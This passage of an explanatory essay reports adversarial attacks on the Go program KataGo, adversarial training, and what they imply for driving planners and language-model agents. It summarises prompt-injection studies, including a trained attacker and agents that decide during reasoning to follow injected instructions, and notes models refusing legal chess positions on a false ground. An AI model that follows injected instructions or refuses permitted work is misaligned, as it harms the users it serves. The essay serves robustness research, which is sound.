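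KataGo's network receives the superko rule and a list of the moves that rule forbids as input, but Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule changes. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of this research, he suggested that the network had generalised too far. The shape often occurs in normal games, where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless, and the choice of superko rule almost never matters, so the network may not have learned the rare exception.

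Wu calls the weakness a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and value networks. Search therefore corrects it more easily than it corrects errors about rings. Pelrine could exploit it against KataGo without search but failed in several attempts when KataGo used 256 and 512 visits. Retraining also removed this version of the weakness. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the same adversary lost all 200 games it played against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

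The researchers had to prevent the adversary from exploiting the training setup too. The adversary learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the unfinished position. At one stage, this happened in 59% of games. Counting such games as losses for the adversary reduced the share to 22%, and a heavier penalty reduced it to zero.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

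The other form of adversarial training alternates between training the network and training the adversary, instead of relying on positions that people selected. Tseng and colleagues began with the undefended KataGo of June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

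KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary, over 200 times the share of games that Wu had first started from cyclic positions. The rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve its general strength. These proportions came from earlier experiments. When games against the adversary supplied at least 20% of the training data, KataGo often became much weaker, and when they supplied 5% or less, it learned the defence more slowly. (The 18% of games supplied about 10% of the data, because KataGo learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary.)

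In every round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary when it searched with 256 visits. It kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because their games were still in its training data. But it rarely won every game, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little.

The defence made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defended version when both used 4,096 visits, though the defended version was still far stronger than any human.

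After the ninth round, the researchers trained the adversary once more. It won 59% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 42% with 65,536, even though it had trained only against KataGo with up to 512 visits.

All the adversaries in this series captured rings, but the details changed. The first built a small living group and led KataGo to surround it with a ring that had an eye. The second made the inner group very large. Some later ones let KataGo enter their territory and then cut off the inner group, and the last used a small diamond-shaped group. A human could defend against all of them in much the same way, but KataGo apparently had to learn each variation separately.

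An outside attacker would not have access to the adversaries from earlier rounds, so the researchers trained a new one directly against the final program. They again started from the early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary still learned to capture rings, and it won 81% of games against the program at 512 visits. Its training used less than 5% as much computation as the program's.

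The researchers named it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari. It leads KataGo to form a ring held together by bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. A bamboo joint is normally secure because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner can play on the other. Near the end, the adversary threatens to split a joint, and KataGo responds by connecting. This fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's stones in atari.

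Another attacker, trained from the finished cyclic adversary, learned to pass on its first few moves and then build a different kind of ring. It won 91% of games against a search of 512 visits. Against a longer search of 4,096 visits, it won only 5%, and the atari adversary won 4%.

These attackers normally used 600 visits, but with only 64, they and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games against their victims. The attackers' wins at 512 visits were therefore not simply a result of searching more than KataGo.

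### What attack and defence cost

Tseng and colleagues measured training compute in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day. Each attacker's total includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Program under attack | Program's training (GPU-days) | Attacker | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's share of program's cost | Games won by attacker |
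|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (undefended) | 21,681 | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 25,888 | Retrained cyclic | 3,378 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 4,476 | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | Cyclic, larger ring | 3,671 | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
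| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Final adversary of the series | 7,337 | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Atari | 1,401 | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | 28,296 | Cyclic, passes at the start | 2,434 | 9% | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |

(Wang and colleagues had estimated the original attack's cost at 14% of KataGo's, not 10%.)

The percentages can be misleading because most of a program's compute goes to ordinary Go training. They show that an attack takes much less compute than building a strong Go program, but not whether it takes less than a defence. The nine rounds offer a better comparison of attack and defence. Retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

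The totals also include work that a later attacker may not have to repeat. Training the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days counting from scratch, but only 293 counting from the adversary trained in 2023.

### Why the attacks keep coming back

In these experiments, a fixed attack is easy to stop because the network only has to learn the positions it produces. An adaptive attack can search for variations that training missed. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of neural networks, describes a similar cycle outside games, in which each defence counters a specific attack and a new attack then gets around it.

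Fights over a ring can vary in a very large number of ways. Wu lists some of the features that can change how they work, including the ring's size, whether it has an eye, how many liberties each group has, and whether the group inside is alive. Once an adversary finds one combination that KataGo misjudges, it has little incentive to explore the others and keeps using that one, so training KataGo against that adversary corrects only a small part of the weakness.

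Tseng and colleagues emphasise poor generalisation as a cause, since KataGo saw many examples of a pattern that amateurs learn easily but failed on slight variations. Wu still puts more weight on the rarity of rings in self-play, and adds that what the network learns from other large fights doesn't transfer well enough.

The nine rounds don't support either explanation alone. KataGo played a large share of its games against adversaries that captured rings, so the number of examples can't have been the only problem. But each adversary mostly repeated one kind of attack, so KataGo saw many similar games and relatively few different fights. We can't tell from this experiment what would happen if the adversarial games were both numerous and varied.

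### How much protection did the training give?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage in Go. This is hard to dispute by the standard of human robustness, because every program they tested lost games that an amateur could have saved. Their strongest attacks also passed the search test for attackers, since KataGo needed a larger increase in visits to beat these adversaries than to beat itself.

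Their results on the computation needed for attacks are more favourable to the defence than this conclusion suggests. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary that passes at the start took slightly more, 2,434 GPU-days, but won only 5% of games against the program from the ninth round at the same number of visits. The only attacker that beat this program at high visits took more than three times as much training as the original and had the advantage of following the defence through every round. *Beyond the Board* also acknowledges that finding attacks against the retrained programs took more computation.

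This advantage disappears when the program does little search. After about 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary learned to exploit the undefended KataGo. Adversarial training therefore seems to have worked best with search in these experiments.

Even at high visit counts, the failure of two attackers is weak evidence of lasting protection, because adversary training is unpredictable. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly learned an attack that worked against long searches. The atari adversary had stopped improving when the researchers ended its training, and nobody knows whether it would have made a similar jump. The adversary from the final round shows that the program still had a weakness at 65,536 visits, which the new attackers failed to find.

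The evidence therefore suggests that adversarial training helps only to a limited extent. It made reliable attacks harder to find when KataGo also searched extensively, but it did not come close to eliminating them.

### Training against more kinds of opponent

Since defence took so much less compute than attack in the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The main obstacle is the compute needed to produce those attacks. The researchers suggest latent adversarial training, which alters a network's internal activations to cause failures and then trains the network to resist the alterations. With this method, the defender would not have to train a complete Go player for every example.

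*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another way to reduce the computation needed. Its method, MADRID, searches for varied situations that a program handles badly, without training an opponent. These could be useful starting positions for self-play. However, an opponent might not be able to steer a real game into them, and fixing the weaknesses MADRID finds would not guarantee that no others exist.

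A related approach trains the program against a population of opponents. Self-play against only the latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player that always chooses rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. A method called PSRO (policy-space response oracles) keeps all the earlier strategies. It mixes them so that no strategy in the collection can exploit the mixture, trains a new player to beat that mixture, and adds it to the collection. Once the mixture contains rock, paper and scissors in equal proportions, no new strategy can gain an advantage.

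In Go, successful population training would eventually add a cyclic attacker to the population, and the program would have to learn to beat it. But each new player would need its own training run, which might miss the attack. In 2022, Czempin and Gleave tested a simpler form of population training in two small simulated environments. They found that new adversaries needed more training to exploit a program that had learned against a larger population. Tseng and colleagues list population methods as promising but did not test them on KataGo.

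DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, is trained to approach an equilibrium without keeping a population. Training penalizes it for moving too far from a reference strategy. This stops the two sides from endlessly adapting to each other's latest strategy, so their play can settle. The resulting strategy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games, this method provably leads to an equilibrium.

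DeepNash shows that the approach can work in a very large game, since Stratego's game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times the size of Go's. But a network trained this way could still be exploitable in Go, because it would have to generalise from the games it played to rings it had rarely seen, and KataGo fails at this.

Rational Policy Gradient, a method from 2025, addresses a problem in cooperative games, where an adversary can make its partner fail by sabotaging the task. The partner learns little from this, so the method requires the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with at least some partner. In Go, players are supposed to make each other lose, so this restriction would not solve KataGo's main difficulty.

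VISA-VIS, which trains on disagreements between the policy and value networks, might also help, but only if the two networks disagree about rings, and they may both be wrong in the same way.

### Defences that change during play

All the attacks on KataGo were trained against a fixed version of the program. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program while an attacker is still trying to learn its weaknesses, so a strategy that beat an earlier version might not beat the current one.

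This could help a program that runs on its owner's servers, where the owner can see every attempted attack. It would help less with KataGo, because anyone can download a copy and train an attack against it in private. Those defending KataGo would then not see the attack until someone used it in a real game.

KataGo's October 2025 release has an experimental feature that learns during use in a more limited way. When the search finds that the network has misjudged a position, the program can store the correction and use it when it returns to earlier positions in the same line of play. This could help someone who explores a cyclic attack and then takes back a few moves. But the feature is off by default, is intended for interactive analysis, and can't correct an error until the search finds it.

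### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments. Tseng and colleagues' last target was the strongest network of its size in May 2024, but that month the project released the first of a larger and stronger series. The researchers did not attack the larger networks because that would have required substantial changes to their software.

KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page about specially trained versions of the program, mentions ongoing training through 2025 to fix blind spots and misjudged positions in the official networks. It also says that Go networks in general remain weaker in situations with very large groups and races to capture.

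In July 2026, KataGo's developers released the first official version that supports transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. They began switching self-play to transformers in late August. By mid-September, they reported that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back.

The change of architecture alone gives little reason to expect robustness, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. But that transformer had no special training on rings, while the project behind the new official networks has been adding ring positions to its training since 2022. The official networks could therefore be considerably more robust than Tseng and colleagues' transformer.

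KataGo's published ratings can't show whether adversarial training makes its networks robust. The project matches a variety of networks to reduce the effect of circular results, but all of them are versions of KataGo, and none has trained specifically to exploit another. The project's 2026 update notes do not mention cyclic attacks.

A match against a strong human cannot show whether adversarial training makes the networks robust. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that Shin, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026 with a two-stone handicap and extra time. The result indicates the gap in ordinary strength between them, but Shin did not win by using the cyclic attack.

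No one appears to have published an attempt to train an adversary against any KataGo network released after May 2024. The win rates of 56% and 75% are for a network that the project has since replaced. The current networks could be harder to exploit, or they could be vulnerable to a variation that nobody has looked for.

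## What do these failures imply for agents that plan in high-stakes settings?

KataGo and Leela play board games, so little is at stake when they lose. Their failures matter more if other agents that plan with learned judgement fail for the same reasons. Language models now browse the web and run software on people's behalf, and learned planners choose a car's path through traffic. The argument from games to such agents has three premises:

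1. High average performance does not limit how badly an agent does in the worst case.
2. A planner spends its effort where its learned judgement points, so longer planning may not correct an error in that judgement.
3. Retraining mainly covers the failures that people have already found.

If all three premises hold, an agent can perform very well, plan at length and train on every known failure, and still fail badly once somebody looks for a new weakness. The attacks on KataGo support each premise in Go. For other agents, most of the evidence comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026. Like the Go attacks, these experiments tested how whole agents behave, not whether their networks contain learned lookahead.

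### Average scores and the worst case

A high average limits how often an agent fails in ordinary use, but the agent may still make a disastrous mistake in one situation out of a thousand. An attacker who can bring about that situation can make the agent fail every time. The cyclic adversary does this by steering its games towards large rings that rarely occur in ordinary games.

Driving planners show a similar gap even without an attacker. Developers often test a planner by comparing its proposed path with the one a human driver took. *CriticalScenes* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous traffic scenes, points out that a planner can do well on this test and still behave unsafely when its own actions change what happens next.

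In a simulator, where the planner's actions do have consequences, the score still depends heavily on the choice of scenes. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, tested planners on ordinary scenes from a benchmark called nuPlan and on the harder interactions in another, InterPlan. Scores run up to 100:

| Planner | Ordinary scenes | Difficult interactions | Rare situations |
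|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 69.6 | 45.9 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 41.6 | 27.8 |
| Plan-R1 | 90.0 | 56.6 | 34.9 |
| AWM-Planner | 90.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 |

PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid score almost the same on ordinary scenes but 28 points apart on the difficult interactions, so testing them only on ordinary scenes would not show this difference.

InterPlan's scenes are hard for planners in general and do not target any one planner. For a more adversarial test, Nie and colleagues trained a traffic model to disrupt Plan-R1, using at most two other road users who had to move realistically. They then tested seven planners in this traffic. All seven did worse, but the average score fell only from 70.2 to 67.5. Plan-R1 lost the most (4.2 points) and the rule-based PDM-Closed the least (1.3). The planners mostly made less progress and kept smaller safety margins, while their collision scores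 changed little.

This result is much milder than KataGo's. The limits on the adversary probably explain part of the difference, since more aggressive attacks caused more disruption but looked less realistic. Driving may also be more forgiving, because a car can often slow down when it meets strange behaviour.

Language models can fail at a more basic level. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 chess positions without pawns. It then rotated each board by 180 degrees, which should leave the evaluation essentially unchanged. The most consistent model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other in only 10.6% of the pairs, and the least consistent model's were in 1.6%.

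The models often misread the rotated board, and so failed before any planning could begin. They declined to evaluate rotated positions 1,367 times, compared with 355 times for the originals. In 818 of these refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

Accuracy did not predict the failure on rotated boards, although more accurate models were generally more consistent under the study's other transformations, such as mirroring. Five of the six models answered without writing out their reasoning, and the answers date from November 2025, so newer models that reason first may do much better.

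### Longer reasoning in language models

Many language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and letting them reason for longer is the closest equivalent to giving KataGo more visits. The resemblance is loose because MCTS applies the exact rules of the game at every step, whereas the language model's own network produces each step of its reasoning. In that respect, longer reasoning is more like the Sokoban network's extra thinking steps.

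Longer reasoning can still help a lot. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that an attacker controlled. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed attack strength, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker planted instructions on a web page, a method called prompt injection.

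The benefit was smaller against people. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with almost no difference among the three levels in between.

Reasoning helped little when the rule was ambiguous, because attackers could find requests that did not clearly break it. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, at all but the lowest level. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops in these cases.

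*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same for 12 open models. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), one model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

They also found a case in which longer reasoning does harm. If an attacker can read or exploit the reasoning itself, every extra token is another chance for something unsafe to appear. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the chance of at least one unsafe token in L tokens is at least

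1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token carried an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the experiments, the share of cases in which one model's reasoning stayed free of injected content fell from about 90% to below 20%. Unsafe reasoning doesn't always lead to an unsafe answer, but some agents use tools while they reason and could act on unsafe reasoning before they answer.

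In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that these results are mixed because extra computation helps more when training has already prepared the model for the kind of material it is attacked with. They tested three related image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training. They told the models to ignore misleading text in each image while an attacker altered the image further. The instruction made the attack much harder against the model with the most adversarial training, made little difference to the one with some, and did not protect the one with none.

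The same paper describes adversarial images that misled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. Longer reasoning does little to help a model that misperceives an image. KataGo's results fit this pattern, since longer search was most effective against new attackers after adversarial training.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to an adversarial policy, a language model trained to write prompt injections against agents that shop, manage code and handle daily tasks. The attacker succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. More reasoning barely helped the target, as the attacker's success rate was 19.4% at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort.

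A possible reason is that reasoning can cause an agent's errors as well as correct them. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) finds that when reasoning agents follow an injected instruction, they decide to do so during their reasoning rather than when they read it.

The premise about planning effort therefore holds only in part. Longer reasoning helps most when the model understands the input and can check its answer against a clear rule, and much less when the model misreads or misjudges the situation. However, these studies measured success rates and did not show that a model's learned judgement directs its reasoning the way a policy network directs MCTS.

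### Training on known failures

In Go, retraining stopped fixed attacks but not newly trained ones. Yin and colleagues found something similar when they tested their attacker on a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that developers had trained to resist adaptive injections. The attacker had never trained against this model, but at least one of its ten attempts succeeded in 87.1% of the test cases.

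After further training against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 82.3% of cases. Meta reports that the next version, 1.3, resists prompt injection better, but the same attacker still succeeded against it in 73.9% of cases without further training.

The results in driving are more encouraging. Nie and colleagues retrained Plan-R1 against their adversarial traffic to produce the AWM-Planner in the table above. Under adversarial traffic, AWM-Planner scored 74.5, compared with 71.7 for Plan-R1, though this was still 3.1 points below its own score in normal traffic. It also did better than Plan-R1 on InterPlan's scenes, so the training carried over to difficult situations that the adversary had not created. The researchers ran only one round of attack and defence, so a new adversary might still find weaknesses in the retrained planner.

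Retraining can also make an agent too cautious. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Adversarial Transfer of Driving Intentions* (2025), a planner trained on dangerous scenes avoided potential collisions but completed less of its routes. Nie and colleagues limited this side effect by penalising the planner whenever its ordinary driving got worse. Without the penalty, its score on ordinary scenes was about two points lower.

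### How a Go attacker differs from a real one

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to favour defenders. KataGo is far stronger than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is itself adversarial, so improving worst-case play need not weaken ordinary play. They argue that if robustness is hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended applications. A web agent, for example, may read almost any text, and no exact rule determines whether it has done the right thing.

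But their attackers also had unusual advantages. They could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, with exact rules and a clear result after every game. The owner of a deployed agent can monitor it, update it, limit how many attempts an attacker gets, or instruct it to abstain when it is unsure.

The results against GPT-5.6-Terra suggest how much a limit on attempts might help. The attacker succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts, and in 45.0% of cases when it had ten. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would have been enough in 87% of cases. The attacker must therefore succeed often in some cases and almost never in others. A strict limit would protect many of the cases in between, but not those where the first attempt succeeds.

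An attacker can also practise on one model and then attack another. The attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra worked on six models it had never trained against, succeeding within ten attempts in 21.8% to 95.4% of cases, depending on the model. A developer who blocks suspicious users can't stop them from practising on another company's model, or on a private copy if the agent's own weights are public.

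Abstaining works only if the agent can detect that it is in trouble. KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win while its rings were in danger, so an instruction to stop when unsure would not have helped. Hu and colleagues instructed language models to reject illegal chess positions, but DeepSeek Chat evaluated 279 out of 500 of them, and the models rejected many legal positions after a rotation.

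The risk also depends on who has a reason to attack. Zaremba and colleagues note that adversaries are rare on the road, whereas language-model agents constantly read material that strangers may have written. For a self-driving car, rare accidental situations probably matter more than deliberate attacks. The Go results are therefore more directly relevant to language-model agents than to cars.

### People have blind spots too

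It would be unfair to demand that a machine have no exploitable weakness, because people fall for optical illusions, confidence tricks and opening traps in chess, and we still trust them with important decisions. Tseng and colleagues cite Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), who found that subtle changes to images influenced people as well as neural networks.

The usual reply is that a person adapts after one loss. Someone who lost a large ring of stones to the cyclic attack would probably watch for it in the next game, whereas a frozen KataGo network keeps losing the same way. However, the Go researchers did not measure how quickly people adapt, and people sometimes fall for the same trick twice.

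There is better evidence that people apply a correction to new attacks more reliably than KataGo does. According to Tseng and colleagues, amateurs can defend against all the attacks in their study virtually 100% of the time, whereas KataGo's defence against one variation often failed against the next.

A developer who corrects a network can distribute the correction to every copy at once, which is an advantage machines have over people. Until then, every copy has the same weakness, whereas a trick that fools one person often fails on the next. The comparison with people is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it is still concerning when an agent fails where an ordinary person would not.

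### Testing with attackers that adapt

Before releasing an agent, a developer can train new attackers against it and report how much computation the training used. This would have found the cyclic attack, but only with a large amount of computation. A developer who stopped after 164 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, would have missed this more serious weakness. By then the original adversary could beat KataGo when KataGo played without search, but it had not yet learned to capture rings.

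The report should also describe how the attackers were trained. Attackers that Yin and colleagues trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra never succeeded, so they had no successes to learn from. Only an attacker that had first trained against less resistant models reached a 45.0% success rate. A developer who used only the direct method could have reported a rate of zero. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* adds that agents need to be run repeatedly on the same input, so a single harmless run is weak evidence.

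In chess, an adaptive attacker might have exposed Leela's bias against sacrifices, but only if it had found a way to win games by exploiting that bias. Ordinary puzzles with known solutions revealed the bias with much less effort.

### Checking answers before acting on them

An agent can also check its consistency during use, for example by rotating a chessboard and raising an alarm if its evaluations differ. This check would have raised an alarm on about 90% or more of the rotated pairs for every language model that Hu and colleagues tested. Alarms that frequent would mainly show that the model was unsuitable for the task.

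Such a check would probably not have stopped the cyclic attack, because rotating the board leaves the ring intact. Changing one stone to break the ring does reveal the error, but someone has to know which stone to change.

For Leela's forgotten puzzles, comparing the policy and value networks works better, because the value network nearly always rated the winning move above Leela's choice. Running the value network once for each legal move, roughly 30 forward passes, would have shown this disagreement. This check might also raise many false alarms in ordinary positions, but Sandmann and colleagues did not measure how often.

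When the rules are known exactly, a program can check an answer instead of comparing two estimates. Trying every legal move would have found the checkmate in one that BT4 missed. Searching two half-moves ahead would have revealed that KataGo's pass lost the game. Ordinary chess software could have rejected the language models' claims about extra kings. Hu and colleagues suggest adding such checks but did not test them.

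Exact checks are less useful against the cyclic attack. KataGo already receives exact liberty counts, and proving that a ring is safe requires working through a long fight that may cover much of the board. No driving simulator is exact, so a plan that succeeds in simulation may still fail on the road. The review *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the lack of realistic simulators as a limit on testing.

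### A second evaluator

Another system can review the agent's decisions, but this helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained might have approved many of KataGo's mistakes, because it also misjudged rings and lost to an adversary trained against it. It had these weaknesses even though its architecture differs from KataGo's and it rarely lost to the original adversary.

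A person would have been a better reviewer in this case, because even an amateur can see that the ring is in danger. Stockfish would probably have caught most of the errors in Leela's forgotten puzzles, since it relies much more on search and there is no reason to expect it to share Leela's bias.

In driving, a rule-based planner could check a learned planner's plans. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* reports that planners trained to imitate people generalise less robustly than rule-based ones when their actions affect the scene. The rule-based PDM-Closed had the smallest drop in score under adversarial traffic, but its score there was 64.2, well below the AWM-Planner's 74.5. It would therefore be more useful for checking a learned planner than for replacing it.

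Two language models may share more weaknesses than their developers expect. In single attempts, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded 18.3% of the time against GPT-5.6-Terra and 6.6% of the time against Google's Gemini-3.6-flash. If the two models failed independently, the same text would mislead both in about 1.2% of attempts. The actual rate could be much higher, because texts that mislead one model may be more likely to mislead the other. The researchers did not report how often the same text misled both.

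### Limits on irreversible actions

An owner can require approval before an agent does something irreversible, such as sending money or deleting files. None of these studies measured how much harm this prevents in a working agent. The findings of *The Window Is in the Reasoning* suggest that approval could help when an agent decides during its reasoning to follow an injected instruction, because the check comes after the decision but before the damage. The paper concludes that intervening during the reasoning requires strong monitors or simulated actions.

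The rule that restricted when KataGo could pass stopped the pass attack, but a later adversary learned to exploit the rule itself. A limit on an agent's actions can therefore create a new weakness, so developers need to test the limit against new attackers too.

Approval rules are best suited to agents whose worst mistakes are single, recognisable acts. They would not have stopped the cyclic attack, because KataGo lost its rings by playing elsewhere on the board, and few of those moves would have looked dangerous enough to need approval. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, they could have made matters worse, because the winning move was usually a sacrifice and the network already favoured safe moves too strongly.
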